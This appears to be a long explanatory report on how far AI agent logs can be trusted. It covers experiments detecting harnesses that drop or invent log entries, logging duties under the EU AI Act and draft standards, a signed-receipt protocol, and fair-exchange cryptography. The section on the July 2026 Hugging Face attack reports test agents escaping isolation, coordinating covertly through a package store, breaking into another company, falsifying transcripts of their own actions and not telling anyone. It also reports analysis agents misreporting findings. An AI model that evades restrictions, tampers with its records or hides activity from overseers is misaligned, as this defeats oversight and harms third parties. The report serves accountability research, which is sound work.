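Omissions were especially hard to detect when the harness had never written the entry. Claude and DeepSeek were asked directly whether each log was faithful. Claude expressed doubt about 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also about 5 of 13 faithful logs. DeepSeek expressed doubt about 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful logs.

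Whether Claude flagged invented entries depended on how the question was worded. When asked whether the log was faithful, it flagged the false sentence about passing tests in all 14 logs, because the logs contained no test output to support it. When asked only what had happened, it quoted that sentence in all 14 cases as something the agent had reported.

### Comparing two logs in both directions

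A reader with one log has nothing to check it against. Dai and colleagues therefore added a second writer at two points that a harness cannot avoid, since it has to call the model and it has to act on the machine. The comparison then works as follows:

1. A program between the harness and the model copies every request and every reply. Another program records each process that starts on the machine and each file that changes. Together these records form a ledger that the harness cannot edit.
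2. A script splits the harness's log into units, each of which is one message from the model, one set of instructions to a tool, or one tool output.
3. For each unit in the ledger's copy of the model traffic, the script looks for the same text in the log. If the text is missing, the harness left it out.
4. For each unit in the log, the script looks for the same text in the ledger. If the text is missing there, the harness invented or rewrote it.
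5. The script ignores mismatches that an honest harness also produces. One example is the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model.

The script has to compare the log and the ledger in both directions. Checking that everything in the ledger appears in the log is the only way to find a reply the harness dropped, because the entries left in the log are still genuine. A sentence the harness added leaves nothing missing from the log, so finding it requires checking that everything in the log appears in the ledger. The script matches text, so it does not have to judge whether an entry sounds plausible.

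| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged as containing false entries |
|---|---|---|
| Harness writes falsely during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Logs from the DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Logs from the GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 runs are the most convincing test, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule before those logs existed. In the DeepSeek test, they wrote some of the exceptions in step 5 after seeing the logs. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the script would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs instead of one.

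The script correctly reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered GPT-5.5 logs, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. It also flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers paired with the ledger of a different task, so its rules were strict enough to catch these mismatches. Zero false alarms in 84 logs is still statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, or more if the runs are not independent.

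An attacker who knows the rules can do better. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 logs. The script caught all 65 attempts that used new text. It missed all 35 that copied a genuine passage to another place, because that text appears in the ledger. After a small repair, the script caught all 50 attempts in a second round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from the harness cline, while the original version had flagged none.

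Giving the models the ledger as extra input did not help them find the fault, and their success rates on the first set of runs changed by two points or less. The study did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so the gains in detection come from the mechanical comparison.

### When the harness gives the model the same false information

The comparison can miss a false log entry if the harness gave the model the same false information. For example, if the harness changes a failed test into a pass before showing the result to the model, the log, the model's next request and the ledger's copy of that request will all contain the false result.

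Dai and colleagues set up this case in 14 runs, 11 of which had a failed result to change. The ledger still exposed all 11 because it also recorded exit codes, the numbers that programs return on finishing to indicate success or failure. It raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

The agents fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the other two, Claude correctly reported the fault as unfixed when it had only the harness's log. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly reported the fault as fixed in both. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that extra records can mislead a reader if they repeat the same falsehood.

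An exit code shows only whether a program reported success, not what it printed. It would be of little use in the cancelled-order dispute, because a program that sends a cancellation can finish successfully even if the seller never receives the message.

### Who would keep the second log outside a laboratory

In the experiment, the researchers both ran the machines and kept the ledger. Their method assumes an honest operator, because whoever owns the database can delete or rewrite the ledger. In the cancelled-order dispute, a ledger kept by the buyer could help the buyer's managers catch a faulty harness, but it would not reassure the seller.

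The company that supplies the model is a better candidate, since it can keep its own copy of every call, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues tested this with only one provider. They retrieved its copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, but all 426 matched.

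A model provider's copy is also incomplete, since it could show that the buyer's model asked for a cancellation at 14:02 but not that the harness sent one. The seller would need the buyer or the provider to release the copy, which might contain confidential business information. If the buyer ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider would have a copy.

A cloud company that rents out the machine could record the processes that run on it, though the study did not try this. Someone would still have to find out whether the cancellation reached the seller.

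Technical overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The ledger added about one millisecond to each model call. Its required content takes up 1.08 times as much space as the logs, or 2.78 times in the format Dai and colleagues used. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before it runs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs from AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and certain systems in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. An agent that only orders goods for a company would probably be in neither group.

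Article 12 requires automatic logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the start and end of each use and the database searched.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep logs. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

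None of the three articles requires the log to be tamper-evident or written by an independent party. The firm whose conduct is in dispute can therefore write the log and hold the only copy. Even if the provider and the deployer each hold a copy, both copies may come from the same software and have the same omissions.

A post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, argues that the Act in effect requires records that a stranger can verify. The author, who is promoting a tool for this, proposes that each action produce a signed, numbered receipt and that independently written software check the receipts. The checker reports a gap if a number is missing, but an action for which the agent's software never issued a receipt leaves no gap. The author also imagines a dispute that begins eighteen months after the event. A firm that keeps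 its logs for only six months would have none left to check.

The logging duties do not apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, Zhao reports, systems for Annex III uses must comply from 2 December 2027, while those in Annex I products have until 2 August 2028.

### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details the Act leaves open. A company that follows a standard formally cited by the EU can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) links two draft standards to Article 12.

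One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard that ISO describes as a set of common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, with an information model to support them. The catalogue entry for the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists auditability among its purposes and gives a publication date of June 2027. Zhao found the international text at the final-draft stage in September 2026.

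Europe's standards bodies have also drafted a standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). It covers terminology, requirements and guidance for logging, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the Serbian standards institute's listing, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1* (2026). National bodies could comment on the draft until 27 July 2026, and Zhao found it awaiting approval on 29 September.

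The public summaries of both standards mention no independent log writer, but they are short, and the full standards could require one. Zhao, who compared current guidance on agent records, could not read the full text of either standard.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a draft for agents called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by one of the people behind the draft, AIMS combines existing standards for identifying software and granting it permissions. A predecessor from March, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), already had systems record in their audit trails which user an agent was acting for. An IETF working group issued its first version of AIMS in September 2026, but the draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duties.

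Zhao reports that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One is the action the agent requested, but the minimum does not include details such as the recipient of an email. A record that meets the minimum could therefore show that the buyer's agent asked to cancel an order, but not which order. Tamper-evidence also would not have exposed the false entries in the hash-chain test.

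AIMS does involve one separate system, the authorization server, whose records can show what the agent was allowed to do but not what it did. Another draft from May, the IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), would combine audit records with references to hardware attestations and receipts from transparency logs, both of which can involve parties other than the operator.

Zhao proposes a more direct change. Standards would call for every operator to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. To protect privacy, the second writer would keep only the details needed for the comparison.

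## What could outsiders establish about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and left each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Investigators had no second writer of the kind Zhao proposes, so they had to work with whatever records the attack left behind.

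*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

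### Who wrote the records

| Record | Writer | Who could have changed or withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI and, to some extent, the agents |
| The message board, with over 70,000 messages and files | The agents | The agents, and OpenAI, which ran the package store |
| Logs from Hugging Face's own systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face and possibly the agents, which gained administrator access to parts of those systems |
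| Logs on a code sandbox outside both companies | The agents | The agents, and whoever ran the sandbox |
| Assurances to the investigators | OpenAI's staff | OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its later write-up, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a rented space for running programs. This was probably the sandbox, rented by a customer from the cloud company Modal, that Wijk and colleagues say the agents took over on the morning of 9 July. Even Hugging Face's most detailed account therefore relies on records that the attackers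 wrote, although OpenAI did not hold them.

These records did not identify the attacker. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of agents was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI held transcripts of the whole attack but did not know it had happened.

The two sides compared their findings on 20 July. OpenAI reports that its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account the agents had been using on an outside storage service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, it had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

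This match is strong evidence because each company found its half separately. OpenAI also had good reason to want a different answer, so its statement counts as an admission, like a seller's log that records a cancellation. The details of the match come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face's timeline also attributes the attack to OpenAI's models.

### Access on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript the investigators saw dates from 7 July or later, and Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's handling of the incident. It also excluded everything after 13 July, although agents compromised OpenAI's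 own infrastructure later that month.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions. They also spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for about 5%. The investigators could not question the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

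OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also disclose that, while drafting, they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

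### Looking for missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators could not tell how much this selection left out, and on 3 August they proposed a broader set. They also offered to continue with the existing data if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because a complete set would take much longer to assemble.

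The investigators used the message board to measure how much was missing from their set of transcripts. An agent must have written each message, so a message with no matching transcript indicates a missing transcript. Dai and colleagues' script used the same idea to find replies that a harness had dropped. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of these 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced a quarter of them.

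The selected transcripts therefore held only a minority of the activity. Because the investigators had measured this gap, OpenAI released data that it had not provided after a general request. It invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set and brought the total to about 1,300. The new set consisted of every ExploitGym transcript from GPT-5.6 Sol or the research model, dated 7 to 13 July, that contained both the board's location and the prefix the agents put before their messages.

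They ran the test again on the larger set:

| Result for 100 random messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They estimate that the transcripts contain only a little over 90% of the activity, because some break off early and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment restarted. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%".

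OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. If a group of messages had disappeared along with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, the result would have been the same, so by Zhao's lemma the test cannot establish that OpenAI withheld nothing. The test would also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the board. Neither possibility seems likely, and OpenAI's willingness to repeat a test that made its first selection look bad is some evidence of good faith.

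The board is a weaker record than its size suggests. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on, which would have made it fairly easy to edit old messages. The investigators had no transcripts from those days. In the transcripts they did have, some agents tried to delete or change messages, but none appeared to succeed. The investigators consider it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board, but they cannot rule it out.

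Less is known about the board that agents used before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package store. OpenAI told the investigators that the replacement erased the earlier messages, but that they were not missing any critical steps from the preceding ten days. The investigators saw one transcript from that period. OpenAI also reports that it preserved the storage from the old package store when it took the system offline on 5 July. If the messages survive there, an outsider could still check whether any critical steps are missing.

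### Working out when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They identified the points where an agent had looked up the time or received a dated reply from a website, then spaced the steps between those points evenly in time.

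To test this, they hid one anchor at a time and predicted its time from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because anchors tend to cluster and the hidden one usually had close neighbours. Where anchors were rare, errors could be much larger, up to about nine hours.

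OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check. The anchors among them were right to within seconds, and the estimates between anchors were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to show that the attack came about a day after the discovery of working credentials, but not to show reliably which of two agents found something first if they were a minute apart. The exact times evidently existed somewhere in OpenAI's systems, and a full set would have made estimating them unnecessary.

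### Who read 1,300 transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. They had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, looked at passages the agents picked out, and checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Hugging Face says that it, too, relied largely on AI to detect and examine the intrusion.

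Wijk and colleagues describe several mistakes that took them some time to catch. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third summarised an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that the agent had described the change dishonestly. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they noticed no instance of this.

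Their figures also depend on how they worded the question. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier scans with looser criteria gave about 50%. The first scan for deception missed the successful tampering altogether. Counts such as "about 700 attackers" come from the same kind of automated sorting, so they are best read as estimates.

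### Did tampering affect the logs?

Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Critics have called this false because the investigators found falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied.

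The finding shows that OpenAI's transcripts are not a fully accurate record of what the agents did, but not that the graders and monitors read those transcripts. The investigators understood that OpenAI ran ExploitGym without any grader that reads transcripts. If so, tampering with the transcripts could not have affected the grading. Whether it affected the monitors is harder to judge. The investigators guess that if OpenAI had used a grader that read transcripts, the grader would have read the same kind they received. If the monitors read that kind too, OpenAI's statement is hard to defend.

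The two accounts may also use "affected" differently. The investigators found no agent that had managed to change an entry after the system recorded it, at least up to 13 July. In that narrow sense the logs' integrity was not affected, even though some entries were false from the start, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment with a hash chain. OpenAI may have meant only this, but a reader could easily take its sentence to mean that the logs were accurate. Comparing the 96 transcripts with the monitors' copies of the same runs would show which account is right.

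### How firm each conclusion is

| Conclusion | Support | Record that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents carried out the attack | Well supported: both companies' evidence matches, and OpenAI admits it | Logs from Modal and the storage service, which had no part in the dispute |
| The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Well supported: Hugging Face reports cutting them off, and the transcripts show credentials failing | Hugging Face's raw access logs |
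| Hundreds of agents coordinated through the board | Well supported, though the exact numbers are estimates | A list of every test run, lodged with an outsider when the runs began |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Probable | More transcripts read by people, and access to the main model |
| Nobody materially altered the board | Probable | A copy of the board, or its hash, held elsewhere before 19 July |
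| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI's word, though the investigators saw no sign of redaction | Hashes of the transcripts, lodged with an outsider as the runs ended |
| OpenAI's customer data was unaffected | OpenAI's word | Access logs from OpenAI's cloud suppliers |
| OpenAI's usual safeguards would have flagged the attack | OpenAI's word | The safeguards' verdicts on the same runs, produced by an outsider |

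Conclusions about the agents' motive are only probable because the two reports disagree about it. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Many had already concluded that their task was impossible, so an answer key would not have helped them much. The investigators had the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence of motive than most inquiries get, but AI readers chose most of the passages the investigators saw.

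Hugging Face's records show which files the agents reached, but they cannot establish why. According to a passage in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents reached no customer content apart from five datasets. Judging by their names and files, these datasets appear to be connected with ExploitGym or the similar test CyberGym. An agent might have opened them to look for answers or for clues about scoring. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the cautious wording about this connection replaced an earlier, stronger statement about answer keys.

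The figure of five datasets appears to come only from Hugging Face, just as other claims come only from OpenAI. A company that stores other people's data has its own reasons to say that a breach was small. Logs from Hugging Face's cloud suppliers could have confirmed the number.

The two reports also disagree on smaller details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI puts the number at 14. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it, so nobody reconciled the figures.

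OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident. Their help may well have improved the report. But OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and the account of what the advisers validated comes from OpenAI, so outsiders have little to check.

Almost all of the records in the table's last column could have been produced with existing technology. If an outsider had held hashes of the log entries, the investigators could have detected any entry that was later changed or removed. To detect entries that were already false when the system wrote them, the investigators would have needed a record from the other end of the action, such as Hugging Face's log of what it received.

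### Who noticed, and when

Some of OpenAI's monitoring worked, but its staff did not act on it in time. OpenAI reports that a security tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to agents using the package store to exchange messages, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

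The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert from its security tool. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

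Reports from the agents would not have closed that gap. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of telling a person what the others were doing. They found between three and six, and none of them went on to do it.

Two other cases from 2026 differ in who was monitoring the agents. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents with access to the live internet. Monitoring outside the agent raised the alarm, so the warning did not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. Dubach notes that OpenAI has said incidents involving the institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

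The other case concerns access on 18 June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Evidence can be lost in that time without anyone tampering with it. If a site keeps its access logs for sixty days, for example, its record of 18 June is gone by the middle of August, and investigators in September have to rely on the records of the party that gained access.

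## Can the service that receives an action testify to it?

For the July attack, investigators would have needed records from the other end of each action to catch entries that were false from the start. An action usually passes through several parties that could keep such a record, but they differ in how much they see and whose side they are on. In the cancelled-order dispute, the party that sees most comes first:

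| Party | What it sees of the cancellation | Whose side it is on |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving service | The message as it arrives, and the reply | The seller's, because the seller runs it |
| Operator's gateway | The message as it leaves, but not whether the seller accepted it | The buyer's |
| Model provider | The model's request to send a cancellation, but not the sending | Neither, though the agent's operator is its customer |
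| Payment network | Nothing, unless a refund follows | Neither, since it serves both sides' banks |

Ranking them by independence nearly reverses the order, with the payment network first, the model provider second, and the two firms' own systems last.

Both rankings depend on the dispute. If the dispute is over whether the agent paid 12,000 dollars, the payment network sees the amount, the payee and the time. If the buyer hired its agent from a supplier and suspects the supplier of editing the log, the service the agent called often has no stake in the outcome. It is then both well informed and independent, so it is the best candidate for a second writer.

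### How a service can sign what it received

Figuera designed a protocol called Sello for this situation. Suppose the buyer's hired agent books lorries with a haulier, and the buyer and the supplier later disagree about what it booked. With Sello, the haulier would produce a receipt as follows:

1. The buyer creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public one goes into the agent's authorization token, a digital pass that the agent shows to services. Whoever issues the token signs it.
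2. The agent sends its booking to the haulier along with the token. The haulier checks the issuer's signature, then accepts or refuses the booking.
3. The haulier writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request, a hash of the reply, the time, and whether the action succeeded, failed or met a refusal.
4. The haulier encrypts the receipt with the buyer's public key and signs the result with its own key. A hash of the token stays readable on the outside.
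5. The haulier sends the receipt to a public transparency log, which only accepts additions, and the log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
6. The buyer searches the log for the hash of the token. For each receipt, the buyer checks the log's proof, looks up the haulier's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The token contains the buyer's key because the haulier can't otherwise know who owns the agent. If the agent told the haulier which key to use, a supplier could substitute its own, and the buyer couldn't read the receipts. Changing the key inside a signed token invalidates the issuer's signature. This protection fails if the supplier also issues the tokens, so the buyer needs to issue them itself or have someone other than the supplier do it.

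Encryption prevents the log's keeper and everyone else from reading the receipt. They can still see which service signed it and which receipts belong to the same token, so they could count how often one agent used the haulier.

Hashing the request keeps receipts small but leaves the buyer dependent on other records. If the supplier has deleted the original booking, the buyer knows that the haulier accepted something at 10:15 but not how many lorries it was for. The buyer could hash a few likely bookings and look for a match. The protocol also allows services to add their own fields, so the haulier could include the number of lorries.

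### Why revocation goes by the log's clock

A service whose signing key has been stolen has to revoke it by announcing a time from which nobody should accept the key. Suppose a thief steals the haulier's key on 3 March and the haulier revokes it from 5 March. On 10 March, the thief signs a false receipt, dates it 1 March and sends it to the log.

Under Sello, a receipt's validity depends on when the log added it, not on the date inside it, so the buyer rejects this one. The haulier's genuine receipts from February remain valid because the log added them before the revocation.

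The rule still accepts false receipts that the thief logged on 3 or 4 March. If the haulier later learns when the theft happened, it could move the revocation back to 3 March, but the buyer would then also have to reject any genuine receipts from those two days. The rule can also reject a genuine receipt that was signed just before the revocation but reached the log just after it. This can happen if services send receipts to the log in the background, as Figuera suggests, so that the agent does not have to wait.

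### What receipts cost, and when there are none

A Sello receipt is 467 bytes, however large the booking. In Figuera's tests, creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time and checking one took about 0.28. Creating receipts for 1,000 calls a second would therefore use a little under half of one processor core. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

These figures come from one author's laptop, an Apple M2, with a mock log running in the same program. They leave out the time to send a receipt over a network and have a real log add it. The cryptography looks fast enough that speed should not keep services from adopting Sello, but Figuera reports that none had done so by May 2026.

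Even if many services adopted the scheme, an agent could act without leaving a receipt. It could delete its owner's files on the operator's machine, which involves no outside service, or it could use only services that haven't joined the scheme. In both cases the owner would see an empty log, as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services sign regular "heartbeat" receipts during a session, so that a gap would suggest interference. Nobody has built this remedy, and the operator could block the heartbeats too.

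A service can also sign a false receipt to help the operator. Sello cannot detect this from the receipt alone. If a real booking would also have involved a payment company and an insurer, the lack of receipts from them is suspicious, but Figuera does not turn this into a formal test.

A dishonest service could also issue a second receipt for an event that happened once. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they have the same signer, token, action, request, reply and time to the nearest second. This rule catches accidental copies better than fraud, because the service writes the time and can choose a different second. It could also count two genuine bookings as one if an agent made them within the same second and received identical replies.

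The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to sign. Figuera suggests that regulators could require receipts, customers might pay more to services that issue them, or payment could depend on them. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) develops the last idea. Its protocol grades evidence and blocks any significant payment if the evidence falls below the grade set for the deal. A haulier would then have to produce evidence that meets that grade to be paid.

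Merchants also come closest to signing routinely when agents make payments. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines signed documents called mandates, one for what the agent is buying and one for the payment, with a receipt for each, and describes their use as evidence in a dispute. The specification requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). UCP describes a matching extension for online shops in which the shopping platform's signature covers the merchant's, so neither can later substitute a different offer. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cautions that the signatures do not show that the signed cart matched what the person asked for, and exist only where a merchant has adopted the scheme.

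### Who signs in the rival schemes

Many other projects call their records "receipts", but you can't tell much from the name about how independent the records are. Figuera compares Sello with seven of these projects. Two more are *AgentBound*, described in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), and the specification in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026).

| Who signs | Schemes |
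|---|---|
| The agent, or the software that runs it | Agent Receipts, Agent Passport System, AARM |
| A gateway or proxy, usually the operator's | Pipelock, AgentROA, Attested Intelligence, Farley's draft for signed decision receipts |
| The agent and a service that enforces its policy | AgentBound |
| The agent's side and the server it calls | Signet |
| The service it calls | Sello |

Figuera concludes that the receiving service signs only in Sello. That seems to understate what Signet does, since Figuera describes Signet's called server as signing its responses with a key that the server holds. Signet does lack a public log and a separate encryption key for the owner.

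Receipts from the agent's side can contain facts that a receiving service never sees. AARM receipts must include who approved an action and which policy allowed it, and AgentBound receipts link each action to the policy used to decide it. Such receipts would help the buyer's managers find out why their agent cancelled an order, though they would do little to convince the seller.

### When the service is the opponent

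Sello assumes that the agent and its operator may lie and that at least one service is honest. In the cancelled-order dispute, the only service involved belongs to the seller, so a receipt is stronger evidence when it goes against the seller than when it supports the seller.

A signed receipt for the cancellation would count against the seller as an admission, but the seller can decline to sign. A missing receipt looks the same whether the seller withheld it or the message never arrived. A receipt that favours the seller is no stronger as evidence than the seller's log. If the seller signs a statement that the buyer's agent ordered twice as many goods, it has only made a lasting record of its own claim. The seller needs the buyer's signature to hold the buyer to the order.

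Tying payment to receipts does not solve this, because it gives the seller a reason to sign for the 12,000-dollar order but not for the cancellation, which loses the seller that money.

The order of Sello's steps makes the problem worse, because the service acts on the request before it writes the receipt. The seller has therefore already read the cancellation when it decides whether to acknowledge it. Reversing the order would expose the seller instead. A buyer with a signed acknowledgement of a cancellation it had not yet sent could wait to see whether prices fell, then choose whether to claim it had cancelled.

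### Why two parties cannot swap signatures fairly

In a fair exchange, either both parties get what they were promised or neither gets anything useful. Here the buyer would give a signed cancellation and get a signed receipt. Each firm wants the other to go first, because whoever receives the other's signature first can stop without sending its own.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that sending more messages back and forth does not help. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, state the result for protocols in which a signature goes from completely unknown to complete with a single message. The argument can be sketched in a few lines:

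- Before the first message, neither firm has the other's signature. After the last, both do.
- Each message gives new information only to the firm that receives it.
- Some message must therefore be the first to complete a signature for either firm. At that moment its recipient has the sender's signature, and the sender does not yet have the recipient's.
- A dishonest recipient stops there.

Adding steps only changes which message is dangerous. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner showed more generally in 1999 that two parties cannot exchange items fairly without a third, a result that *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) calls "a foundational truth". Waiting for the other side does not solve the problem either. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that if messages can take any length of time, an honest firm cannot tell a partner that has quit from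 one with a slow connection.

*Fair Exchange in Strand Spaces* (2009) notes that the impossibility applies to deterministic protocols, which make no random choices. A randomised protocol by Even and colleagues gets around it but gives a weaker guarantee. The two sides take turns revealing small pieces of their secrets, so that at every stage each needs about the same amount of computing to work out the rest of the other's secret. If one firm quits partway, the other needs at most about twice as much computing to finish as the firm that quit. This depends on the two having similar computing power, which a small buyer and a large seller may not have.

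### A third party that holds the key

Zhou and Gollman (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, use a third party but give it very little to do. Applied to the cancellation, their protocol has five messages:

1. The buyer encrypts the cancellation and sends it to the seller with a signature and a label for the exchange. The seller cannot read it yet.
2. The seller signs a receipt for the encrypted message and returns it.
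3. The buyer sends the decryption key to the third party, signed and with the same label.
4. The third party signs a confirmation containing the key and publishes it in a directory, where the seller collects it.
5. The buyer collects the same confirmation.

If the seller denies receiving the cancellation, the buyer shows a judge the seller's receipt and the third party's confirmation. The label links the two, so the judge can conclude that the seller had the encrypted message and could have obtained the key. If the buyer denies cancelling, the seller shows the buyer's signature from the first message and the same confirmation. The third party never has to handle the cancellation.

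Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, checked this reasoning with a proof-checking program. They found that the seller's evidence proves the buyer sent the message, while the buyer's evidence proves only that the seller could read it. That should be enough in practice, since if proof of reading were required, a seller could escape any notice by leaving it unopened.

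The protocol has two weaknesses in the cancelled-order dispute. First, none of the five messages, as Bella and Paulson describe them, contains a time. The buyer could prove that it cancelled but not that it did so before the dispatch at 14:10, so the third party would have to include the time in its confirmation.

The other is that the seller can refuse to send the receipt in step 2. The exchange is still fair in the technical sense, because the buyer has not released the key and the seller cannot read the message, but the buyer still owes 12,000 dollars. A seller with a customer's order waiting in the warehouse can guess what an encrypted message from that customer contains, and it loses nothing by not replying.

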